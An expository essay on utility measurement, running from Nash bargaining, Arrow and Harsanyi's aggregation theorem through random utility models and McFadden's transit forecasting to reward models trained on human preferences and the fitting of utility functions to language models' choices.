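Nash derived the product of the bargainers' utility gains from four conditions. No other agreement may be better for one bargainer without being worse for the other. Bargainers in symmetrical positions must gain equally. The units and zeros of their utilities must not affect which agreement they choose. Removing agreements they would not have chosen must not change their choice.

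To see why these conditions lead to the product, we can choose units so that each person gains 1 from the agreement with the largest product of gains. No available agreement can then give gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement, and otherwise (1, 1), would have a larger product. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, the bargainers would be in symmetrical positions, so they would choose (1, 1). Removing the pairs that aren't actually available must not change their choice, so they still choose (1, 1).

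Changing the unit or zero of either person's utility leaves the solution unchanged, but other increasing transformations can change it. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 euros, and get nothing if they disagree. If both have utility proportional to money, each gets 50. If Ben's utility is the square root of his money instead, the product is largest when Ann gets about 67 euros and Ben 33. Ben ranks sums of money as before, but he is now more cautious about gambles. This result is plausible as a prediction, because someone more afraid of ending up with nothing may settle for less. It is harder to defend as a fair division, since Ben may be cautious only because he is poor.

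### What comparisons a sum requires

To say that Ann would gain more from the ticket than Ben, we need a common unit for their utilities, but not a common zero. Adding 100 to all of Ben's utilities raises the total for each option by 100, so the better option stays the same. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) calls this combination of cardinal utility and a shared unit "cardinal unit comparability".

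Other ethical theories need different comparisons. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society by how well off its worst-off members are. If we measure this by utility, we need to compare people's levels of utility but not their gains. Ordinal utility is enough for that, provided a single ranking covers everyone's situation. Friedman, in *In Defense of Cardinal Utility*, makes the same point against economists who think ordinal utility by itself rules out comparisons between people. Comparing gains does require cardinal utility because, as Harsanyi explains, if we can compare each of Ann's gains with Ben's, we can also compare Ann's gains with each other.

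Some economists have looked for the common unit in perception. They count how many just noticeable steps lie between two options for each person, and treat every step as equally important. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, quotes a counterexample by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Two voters disagree about which of two candidates should win. One cares about a single issue and sorts a hundred candidates into those for it and those against it, so only one step separates the two for him. The other can tell all hundred apart, and 99 steps separate the two for him. It doesn't follow that the second voter cares 99 times as much about who wins, or even that he cares more.

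Harsanyi thought we could compare utilities by understanding why people differ. If Ann and Ben had the same tastes, we could assume that they get the same enjoyment from the same seat. Their tastes differ because of their upbringing, genes and experience, but the psychological laws that connect these causes with enjoyment are the same for everyone. We know little about these laws, so our comparisons are often mistaken, but that doesn't make them meaningless. Harsanyi admitted that if a group claims to love an esoteric kind of abstract art that we don't like, we may have no way to find out whether its members enjoy it as much as they say.

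This is a reasonable defence of everyday comparisons, but it relies on evidence from psychology and sympathy, and the VNM theorem adds no further support.

### Arrow's rankings

In 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could rank its options using only its members' rankings. He assumed that utility is "not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics" (quoted in Pearce, 2021, *Individual and Social Welfare*).

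Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose Ann ranks tea first, coffee second and milk third, Ben ranks coffee first, milk second and tea third, and Carl ranks milk first, tea second and coffee third. Two of the three prefer tea to coffee, two prefer coffee to milk, and two prefer milk to tea, so the majority's preferences form a circle.

Arrow proved that this is not a peculiarity of majority voting. He required a rule for forming a social ranking to meet four conditions:

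- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no rule meets all these conditions and always gives a complete and transitive social ranking.

Pearce argues that rankings leave out information that anyone making the decision would want. In his example, four of five children prefer option x to option y, and the fifth prefers y. Someone who knows only this might choose x. But suppose x gives the four children a choice of 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth child will die of an illness under x and recover under y. Then y is obviously the right choice, even though no child's ranking has changed.

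As Blackorby and colleagues explain, we can avoid Arrow's result by letting the social ranking depend on utilities that are comparable between people. Adding utilities then gives a complete and transitive ranking. Arrow's theorem is therefore not an argument against adding up welfare if we have evidence for the comparisons this requires.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi found a different argument for adding utilities. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he accepted that the older idea of social welfare, as a sum of utilities that we can measure and compare by intuition, had not survived the criticism of Pareto's followers. He started instead from how people and society rank lotteries, and assumed that

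- each person's ranking satisfies the VNM axioms,
- the social ranking, which one can think of as an impartial observer's, satisfies them too, and
- if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent between them too.

The last assumption is a weak version of the Pareto principle. Harsanyi's theorem says that the social ranking then has a VNM utility W of the form

W = w₁·u₁ + … + wₙ·uₙ + constant,

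where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' VNM utilities. These assumptions allow some weights to be zero or negative. To guarantee positive weights, we can add that a lottery is socially better than another if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Harsanyi suggested a stronger condition of this kind in a footnote.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with two people. Suppose Ann and Ben will each get a drink, and any combination is possible. For both of them, tea is best and has a utility of 1, and milk is worst and has a utility of 0. By the Pareto principle, the social value of an outcome depends only on Ann's utility a and Ben's utility b, so we can write it as W(a, b). We set W(0, 0) at 0. Now compare two lotteries:

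- an even chance of (a, b) or (0, 0)
- an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, b)

Both lotteries give Ann an expected utility of a/2 and Ben b/2. Each of them is indifferent, so society must be indifferent as well. Since society goes by expected utility, the average of W(a, b) and 0 equals the average of W(a, 0) and W(0, b), which means that

W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

We still have to find W(a, 0). Ann considers a drink with utility a exactly as good as a lottery that gives her tea with probability a and milk otherwise. If Ben gets milk in any case, he doesn't mind which of these she has. Society must therefore be indifferent too, so W(a, 0) = a·W(1, 0). The same argument for Ben gives W(0, b) = b·W(0, 1), and so

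W(a, b) = a·W(1, 0) + b·W(0, 1).

The weights W(1, 0) and W(0, 1) are the social values of giving tea to only Ann or only Ben. They come from the observer's ranking, and Ann's and Ben's preferences don't determine them. If we double Ben's utilities, his weight halves and the social ranking stays the same. This removes the reversal in the ticket example, but the theorem doesn't settle who should get the ticket, because an observer who favours Ann and an observer who favours Ben can both satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions.

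Someone who cares about equality may reject the comparison of the two lotteries. Let a and b both be 1. The first lottery gives both people tea or both people milk. The second always gives one person tea and the other milk. Ann and Ben each have an even chance of tea either way, but only the first lottery guarantees that neither ends up worse off than the other. Other critics reject the assumption that society should follow the VNM axioms. They can point to Machina's mother, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child directly. Her preference violates the axioms if we describe the outcomes only by who gets the treat.

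### The objection of Sen and Weymark

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted that the theorem is valid but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, find two objections in Sen and Weymark's work.

Weymark argues that the sum is only one way to write the social ranking. If Ann and Ben have equal weights, society ranks outcomes by a + b. If we instead represent their preferences by eᵃ and eᵇ, the product of those numbers gives the same ranking. As with Ann's lotteries, we get a sum because we chose to represent preferences by expected utilities.

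Sen objects that a utilitarian wants to add up welfare, and Harsanyi's theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities". Bea and Carl both have the square root of money as their VNM utility. Carl's satisfaction also follows the square root, but Bea gets the same satisfaction from every euro. Suppose 100 euros would give each of them the same amount of satisfaction, which we call 1. If we divide 100 euros between them, we get these totals.

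| Carl's and Bea's shares | Sum of VNM utilities | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| 25 and 75 | 1.37 | 1.25 |

The VNM utilities are scaled so that 100 euros has a utility of 1 for each person. For 100 euros, the sum of these utilities is highest with an equal split, while total satisfaction is highest when Carl gets 25 euros and Bea 75. No fixed weights would make the weighted sum and total satisfaction highest at the same division for every amount. If we give Bea's utility enough weight that the weighted sum for 100 euros is also highest at 25 and 75, the weighted sum for 400 euros is highest when Carl gets 100 and Bea 300, but total satisfaction is highest when Carl gets 25 and Bea 375.

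### Harsanyi's defenders

Harsanyi did not understand what Sen was asking for. He replied that if society should maximise a weighted sum of VNM utilities, refusing to call those utilities welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, suggests that Harsanyi may have thought a concept has no content unless there is a way to measure it, while Sen was willing to rely on introspection. She rejects both positions.

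Greaves's own defence is that words like "well-being" did not refer to a single quantity before decision theory. Everyone could agree that one life was better than another without there being a fact about how much better. She compares this to calling one box twice the size of another, which could mean twice the height, side area or volume. On this view, Harsanyi was entitled to make the concept precise by using VNM utility, and Sen could not accuse him of measuring the wrong quantity.

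There are other ways to make "well-being" precise. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in another, which assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. The woman who refused a 60 per cent chance of doubling her remaining 30 years had a VNM utility above 0.6 for those 30 years, on a scale where death is 0 and 60 years is 1. If all the years are equally good, adding them up gives 0.5. Greaves can say that "well-being" was indeterminate between these scales. But then we could also have made utilitarianism precise by adding up years, and Harsanyi's theorem would not support that version.

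Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen without redefining welfare. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that each person's welfare must then be a positive affine transformation of that person's VNM utility.

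Carl's VNM utility is his satisfaction, c, and Bea's is √s, where s is her satisfaction. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian's VNM utility is therefore a weighted sum, v·c + w·√s. The utilitarian must be indifferent between outcomes with the same total satisfaction, so giving 1 unit of satisfaction to Carl alone must be as good as giving it to Bea alone, which requires v = w. The same comparison with 0.25 units requires 0.25v = 0.5w. Positive weights can't satisfy both equations, so a utilitarian who counts satisfaction as welfare can't meet all of Harsanyi's conditions in a society that includes Bea.

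Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that the theorem is relevant to utilitarianism after all, though the weights may be unequal. This seems right, but a utilitarian can also respond by giving up the Pareto principle for lotteries. When Bea refuses a gamble that would raise her average satisfaction, such a utilitarian would say that her caution is bad for her and that society needn't respect it. The dispute is then about whether people's attitudes to risk should count, which is easier to argue about than the meaning of "utility".

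Another strategy is to compare people's VNM utilities with separate evidence about the size of their gains. The appliance-swapping method, which Baccelli and Mongin defend, could in principle use choices to distinguish Bea from Carl without asking either to introspect. If such evidence agreed with someone's VNM utilities, as judgments of strength and gambles did on average for the students in Cachan, we would have some reason to treat VNM utility as that person's welfare. But Fleurbaey and Mongin warn that assuming this agreement as an axiom would beg the question against Sen.

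Gustafsson and Kowalczyk draw a more limited conclusion from the theorem. Suppose that well-being is measurable and comparable, and that everyone's VNM utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units each, the sum of their utilities is about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, it is about 3.2. The equal outcome is therefore better, even with the same total well-being. Giving extra weight to the worse off in this way is called prioritarianism. Utilitarianism follows only if VNM utility increases linearly with well-being. So given Harsanyi's assumptions and impartiality between people, an argument for the right attitude to risk is also an argument for the right attitude to inequality, and vice versa.

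### Welfare measures from rankings

Some economists have tried to measure welfare using ordinal evidence without equating it with VNM utility. Franz Dietrich argues in *Welfare vs. Utility* that plausible working hypotheses lead to a different measure, which reflects how strongly outcomes affect a person's welfare but rests on evidence such as choices or people's own comparisons of their situations. The measure depends heavily on those hypotheses. Bea and Carl rank all sums of money and all gambles in the same way, so a method that uses only those rankings will give them the same welfare scale, which is wrong for at least one of them.

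Piacquadio says that his measure depends on ethical choices. He takes a series of increasingly large sets of options and measures a person's well-being by the set whose best option for her is exactly as good as what she has. The sets could be budgets at fixed prices, such as 1 for X and 2 for Y. The consumer whose preferences we represented by xy would choose (6, 3) with a budget of 12, so having that bundle gives her a well-being of 12. Having (4, 4) gives her a well-being of about 11.3, because it is as good for her as the best bundle she could buy with that budget. These numbers depend only on her indifference curves, so they stay the same if we represent her preferences by (xy)³.

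Fairness conditions then determine how to rescale these numbers and add them across people. One condition is that society should not object when a person gives some goods to a worse-off person with the same preferences. We can then use the comparisons without claiming to have discovered a unit of satisfaction. However, when people have different tastes, changing the reference prices can change who counts as worse off, so someone has to defend the choice of prices.

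### Sharing out influence

Andrew Critch's essay *VNM expected utility theory* suggests another use for sums of VNM utility. A group can make a joint decision by adding up its members' weighted utilities, where the weights determine how much influence each member has.

Suppose Ann and Ben are deciding which charity should get a donation, and neither will benefit from it. Doubling the weight on Ben's utilities gives him more power, because the decision is more likely to go his way, but it may not increase his welfare.

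The essay proposes giving everyone's utilities the same average and spread, so that no member can dominate the group by reporting enormous numbers. In the ticket example, this turns Ann's 10 and 0 into 1 and −1, and Ben's 0 and 6 into −1 and 1, so the sums tie. They tie because the rule gives Ann and Ben an equal say, not because the two would enjoy the concert equally. An equal say may be what we want when a group shares a decision, but not when we want to know who would benefit most.

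### Experienced utility

Kahneman contrasted experienced utility with decision utility, the utility that explains a person's choices. The two can differ even for a single person.

In 1993 Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson, Charles Schreiber and Donald Redelmeier published an experiment on this in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. They asked 32 men to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14 degrees Celsius. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water slowly warmed to 15 degrees, which was still unpleasant. The men then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 chose the long one.

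Kahneman and his colleagues explained this by how people remember pain. People's memory of pain depends heavily on the worst moment and the end, and little on how long the pain lasted. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first 60 seconds of both trials, and 6 for the last 30 seconds of the long one. The total over time is 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. But the average of the worst and final moments is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so the men remember the long trial as less bad.

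If we inferred utilities from these choices, the long trial would get the higher number for most of the men. Yet it contains all the discomfort of the short trial and more. As long as the extra half-minute was painful, we don't need a cardinal pain scale to conclude that the long trial was the worse experience while it lasted. Adding up moments to compare a short intense pain with a long mild one, as Bentham wanted to, does require a cardinal scale, with a zero where an experience is neither good nor bad.

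One could object that how an experience ends is part of what makes it good or bad, and that the men will live with the memory longer than with the pain. This objection may justify some choices of the long trial. It is also a reason not to equate welfare with the sum of momentary feelings, but anyone who accepts it still has to say how much the memory counts toward welfare.

### Are happiness ratings ordinal or cardinal?

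Surveys offer more direct evidence about how people feel. Respondents choose, for example, between "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", and researchers often score these answers 1, 2 and 3 and compare averages.

These averages depend on how the answers are scored, even when every scoring keeps them in the right order. Suppose everyone in one group answers "pretty happy", while in another group 45 per cent answer "not too happy" and 55 per cent "very happy". If we score "not too happy" as 1, "pretty happy" as 2 and "very happy" as 3, the averages are 2 and 2.1, so the second group looks happier. If we score "pretty happy" as 2.5 instead, the averages are 2.5 and 2.1, and the first group looks happier.

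Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that the problem is more basic, because people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. Suppose 30 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another say they are "very happy", and everyone else says "pretty happy". The first group seems happier whatever scores we use. But its "very happy" members might be barely happy enough to choose that answer, while those in the second group are ecstatic, so the second group's average happiness could be higher. Bond and Lang found that they could reverse the standard results in nine well-known areas of research, including how happiness changes with age and with national income, by rescaling happiness in ways they considered plausible.

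Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald replied indirectly in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022). They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in three countries to test whether ratings predict what people do next. People who gave lower ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it, and the relationship was close to a straight line. A single rating also predicted these actions better than a set of economic and social facts about the person.

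This is strong evidence that the ratings carry information, but weaker evidence that the steps between them are equal. Suppose the chance of quitting a job rises by 2 percentage points when the satisfaction rating falls from 8 to 7, and by another 2 when it falls from 7 to 6. The two falls in actual satisfaction may be equal, but the second may be larger if people who are already dissatisfied react less to each further loss. To infer equal steps in satisfaction from equal steps in behaviour, we have to assume that behaviour changes in proportion to satisfaction.

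In *Happy Times* (2023), Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer proposed using response times to get more information from the same surveys. People tend to answer faster when their happiness is far from the border between two answers, so someone who quickly says "very happy" is probably well above that border. Liu and Netzer confirmed this pattern in an online experiment and used response times to test the usual assumptions about how happiness is distributed within each answer. They rejected the assumptions in some cases but found the standard methods' conclusions broadly sound. Their method helps with the problem of Bond and Lang's ecstatic minority, but it relies on a stable relationship between speed and distance from the border.

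Researchers can also compare medians. If the middle person in one group answers "very happy" and the middle person in another answers "pretty happy", no increasing transformation of happiness reverses the order. The comparison works only if both groups mean the same thing by their answers, and Bond and Lang's tests consistently rejected that assumption. A median also ignores how much the people above and below it gain or lose, so it can't replace the utilitarian's total.

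We can add up ratings across people only if a step from 6 to 7 is worth as much for Ben as for Ann. Following each person over time avoids some of the differences in how people use the scale, as long as each person's use of it stays the same. We could then learn that a concert usually raises Ann's rating by one point and Ben's by two, but before giving Ben the ticket we would still need a reason to think that his points are as large as Ann's.

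## Utility fitted to noisy choices, from 1959 to 2026

People often choose differently when they face the same options twice. Mosteller and Nogee dealt with this by measuring a player's utilities from the bets he accepted half the time. Other frequencies are informative too. If Ann takes tea over milk 95 times in 100 and tea over coffee only 60 times in 100, her preference for tea over milk seems stronger than her preference for tea over coffee. A random utility model estimates utilities from such frequencies. It assumes that an option's value to a person at a given moment is its utility plus a random term, and that she chooses the option with the highest value at that moment.

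### Thurstone, Luce and McFadden

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927. He assumed that the random terms follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and applied the model to judgments such as which of two crimes is more serious.

Duncan Luce started from the frequencies themselves in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). He assumed that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If Ann is twice as likely to take tea as coffee when there is nothing else, she is still twice as likely to take tea as coffee when there is also milk. Each option then has a positive weight, and a person's chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of everything on offer. If we write each weight as e^u, where u is the option's utility, we get the logit formula:

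P(A) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B) + …).

In 1974 the American economist Daniel McFadden based a method for studying choices on this formula. The formula follows from a random utility model if the random terms are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution, which means that it is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)).

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a proof. The probability density for an option with utility u to have the value x is e^(u−x)·exp(−e^(u−x)). Each other option j has a value below x with probability exp(−e^(uⱼ−x)). Multiplying all of these gives the density for the first option to have the value x and be the best:

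e^u · e^(−x) · exp(−S·e^(−x)),

where S is the sum of e^u over all the options. Only the factor e^u depends on which option we started with, so each option's chance of being the best is proportional to its own e^u.

With two options, the natural logarithm of the odds equals the difference in utility. Suppose a person chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 88 per cent of the time. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 and 7.3 to 1, and their logarithms are about 1 and 2. The utility of A should therefore be about 3 above that of C, which gives odds of about 20 to 1, so she should choose A over C about 95 per cent of the time. Her choices between A and C, not yet observed, could show this prediction to be wrong.

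### The noise sets the spacing

In the example, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. But this ratio depends on the assumption of Gumbel noise. With Thurstone's normal noise, the same frequencies give slightly different gaps. (The unit in the last column is the standard deviation of the difference between two random terms.)

| | Gumbel noise | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B (73%) | 1.0 | 0.61 |
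| Gap between B and C (88%) | 2.0 | 1.18 |
| Second gap divided by the first | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Predicted frequency of A over C | 95% | 96% |

We would need more than a thousand choices between A and C to tell these predictions apart. The assumed kind of noise matters more when choices are lopsided. If a person chooses A over a fourth option 999 times in 1,000, the utility gap between those two options is 6.9 times the gap between A and B with Gumbel noise, but 5.0 times with normal noise. Both assumptions put the options in the same order, so the frequencies are better evidence for the ranking than for the sizes of the gaps.

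The noise also sets the unit in which utility is measured. Suppose Ann chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time and Ben does so 88 per cent of the time. Ben may care twice as much about the difference, or he may care as much as Ann does and be half as erratic. Both explanations fit the same choice frequencies, so those frequencies can't give us the common unit we would need to add Ann's utility to Ben's.

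A person who prefers A to B and chooses without noise would pick A every time, and so would someone whose utility gap between the two was ten times as large. Their choices between A and B would reveal only an ordinal ranking. We can learn more about the size of people's preferences when their choices are inconsistent, which is a little odd and should make us cautious about what the size means. It may reflect how easily people can tell two options apart.

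### Forecasting the use of a new railway

Economists usually observe one choice from each of many people instead of many choices from one person. The random term then stands for whatever the researcher can't see. Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a person who always takes her best option can seem to choose at random to an observer who knows only some of her circumstances.

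McFadden described each option by its features and estimated a weight for each feature. With these weights, we can predict how many people will choose an option that doesn't exist yet. Suppose commuters' choices between cars and buses suggest that each minute of travel lowers utility by 0.05 and each dollar lowers it by 0.25. A dollar then matters as much as five minutes. We can calculate the utility of a planned train from its timetable and fares, then put that utility into the logit formula.

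| | Minutes | Cost | Utility | Share without train | Share with train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 | $4 | −2.50 | 68% | 44% |
| Bus | 60 | $1 | −3.25 | 32% | 21% |
| Train | 45 | $2 | −2.75 | | 35% |

McFadden and his colleagues made a forecast of this kind before the Bay Area Rapid Transit system opened around San Francisco in the 1970s. They predicted that 6.3 per cent of commuters would use it, while the official forecast was 15 per cent. The actual share was 6.2 per cent. McFadden later admitted that they had been lucky to come so close, given the margin of error in their estimates.

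This tested prediction beyond the fitted choices, because the commuters had never been able to take these trains. The prediction worked partly because trains differ from buses and cars in ways that already mattered to commuters, such as time and cost. McFadden could not have predicted train use from a utility function that only gave one number to "car" and one to "bus".

The formula can also predict badly when two options are very similar. Suppose a second company starts running identical buses on the same route at the same price. The logit formula treats them as a new option with a utility of −3.25, and predicts that the share of people who drive will fall from 68 to 51 per cent. In fact hardly anyone would give up driving because a second, identical bus was available. Whatever makes a commuter like one bus today makes her like the other too, so the random terms for the two buses are not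 independent. Debreu raised a similar objection to Luce's assumption in 1960, and economists have since developed models in which similar options share part of their random terms.

### Learning a score from human judgments

Developers of language models use the two-option logit formula to train their models. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a score, so that differences in score predict people's picks. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. They call the formula the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952.

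If people split evenly between two responses, the reward model gives the responses similar scores. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split can also mean that the difference is large but hard to notice, for example when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one response over the other are the true difference in value multiplied by the attention people give it, plus any bias towards one of the responses. Even without bias, the choices reveal only the product of the value difference and attention, and collecting more choices doesn't separate the two.

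If attention varies from one comparison to the next, the fitted scores can be in the wrong order. Suppose the true values of three responses are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Product | Share choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if people compare each pair 100 times, B wins 118 comparisons and A wins 110, because B's advantage over C is obvious. When all pairs are compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by number of wins, so B gets the highest score.

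If a single score explained the data in this example, the logarithms of the odds would add up, as they did when we predicted 95 per cent from 73 and 88. The logarithm is 0.2 for A over B and 1 for B over C, so it should be 1.2 for A over C, but it is 0.2. Xing proves that scores can fit the frequencies exactly only if the logarithms add up in this way around every circle of comparisons. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, the departures from this condition were larger than chance would explain.

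The condition can't detect every problem, though. If people consistently favour long answers, for example, a score that rewards length may fit their choices perfectly. That score predicts what people will pick when they judge the same way, but not what they would think after checking the answers carefully.

### Which improvement matters more

Even when people notice every difference, their choices may not show which differences are important. Suppose a developer has to choose between two versions of a language model. Version A gives sound advice on a medical question, while version B makes a dangerous mistake. B writes a slightly better poem, so each version wins one comparison.

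If avoiding the mistake is worth 100 to the developer and the better poem is worth 0.2, version A is the right choice. If the values were swapped, B would be the right choice, but each version would still have one win. An algorithm given only the wins must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can find a developer's favourite model for every possible set of preferences and every set of available models if its data record only which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They assume that the developer's preferences between whole models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The theorem doesn't imply that such algorithms usually do badly. Counting wins would often work if improvements on different prompts mattered about equally.

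Choice frequencies may not show how much better one answer is than another. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and a similar share prefers one without dangerous medical advice, so fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements about the same size. Real datasets also usually contain just one choice for each pair of responses, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency.

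Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five people did this for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. They reported that it took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than picking the better response. One high amount was for a question about common data structures, where the worse response was only the error message "#NAME?". One low amount was for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

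They then trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone, and used both to predict amounts held out from training. The first model's average squared error was about 56 per cent smaller. This shows that the amounts contain a learnable pattern that the choices alone don't supply. It is weaker evidence that the amounts measure what matters, since the first model was trained on the same kind of answer it had to predict. Whitfill and Slocum also report that language models trained with the amounts did better on separate benchmarks, which is more relevant to a developer.

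Treating the amounts as cardinal utility requires further assumptions. Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is proportional to money. Nobody had to pay the amounts they named. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation. As with Critch's proposal for group decisions, this stops anyone from dominating the result by naming enormous sums, but it doesn't show that a typical improvement matters equally to everyone.

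Another approach is to use how quickly people answer, as Liu and Netzer did for happiness. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by speed, assuming that people answer faster when their preference is stronger. Some people answer faster than others whatever the question, so the method can limit its comparisons to times from the same person. In tests with simulated choices and response times, it matched the standard method with 61 to 83 per cent as much data. The experimenters programmed the simulated people to answer faster when their preferences were stronger, so these tests show that the method can use this relationship, but not how strong it is in real people.

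### What behaviour reveals about rewards

A commuter's choice of route is part of a longer plan, in which each step affects what she can do next. Researchers in machine learning describe such an agent by a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The agent cares about the total reward, usually giving less weight to later rewards. Working out the reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust show how closely it resembles the models that economists have developed from McFadden's work.

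Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose an agent at home can walk to the office or go to a bus stop and take the bus from there. A reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much as an immediate one. Here are two reward functions.

| Action | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk from home to the office | 6 | 6 |
| Go from home to the bus stop | 0 | 9 |
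| Take the bus from the stop | 10 | 0 |

Going to the stop is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 with the first function and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 with the second. Walking is worth 6 with both. By the logit formula, the agent goes to the stop about 95 per cent of the time whichever function is correct, so we could watch it for years without finding out whether it likes the bus ride or the trip to the stop.

Now suppose roadworks block the way, so heading for the stop leads to a dead end with no further rewards. With the first function, heading for the stop is now worth 0, so the agent will nearly always walk to the office. With the second, heading for the stop is still worth 9, so the agent will still do it about 95 per cent of the time.

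Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 exactly how much freedom there is. As Kang states the result, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in a given environment if and only if their difference has the form

r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = Φ(s) − β·E[Φ(s′)].

Here s is the situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, β is the weight on the next step, and E is the average over what might happen next. Φ can be any bounded function of the situation. In the example, Φ is −10 at the bus stop and 0 everywhere else. This theorem assumes we know β and how the environment works, and that we know the agent follows the logit formula. If we don't, more reward functions will fit.

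Unlike positive affine transformations, these can change the ratios of differences between rewards, and even the order of the rewards. The bus ride has the highest reward of the three actions in the first function and the lowest in the second. But within each situation, the differences between the agent's values for its available actions stay the same, and the logit formula uses only those differences.

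Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every situation. If we know that walking is worth 6 to our agent and the bus ride is worth 10, only the first reward function remains. If we only assume these values, we can still predict what the agent will do on the old streets, but we may be wrong about what it will do when there are roadworks.

This matters less when the environment stays much the same. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used a model with 360 million parameters to learn travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. If the roads change little, a route planner can be useful without determining whether people enjoy a scenic road or dislike the alternative.

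### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers have also used random utility models to study what language models themselves prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The experimenters asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and calculated how often the model chose each one.

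They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model, in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and its own amount of noise σ(x):

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap measured in standard deviations into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. With the same gap but a variance of 2 for each outcome, the figure falls to 69 per cent.

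Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle, and a utility function fitted their choices well. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

A good fit shows mainly that a model ranks the outcomes consistently. To test whether the spacing between utilities means anything more, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, as if it were one more outcome, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. If the two agree, the model has what they call the expected utility property. They found that the two agreed more closely in more capable models.

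This test is useful because it checks the spacing against something other than the assumed noise. As with Ann's drinks, a different spacing in the same order would imply different choices between lotteries. Agreement across many lotteries would be evidence that the fitted numbers work as VNM utilities, at least for questions of this kind.

### When the question changes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula Luce used. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) therefore treat the logits of a model that has to answer "A" or "B" as its utilities plus a constant, multiplied by a scale factor. With some models, researchers can read the logits directly, so they don't have to estimate them from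 repeated choices.

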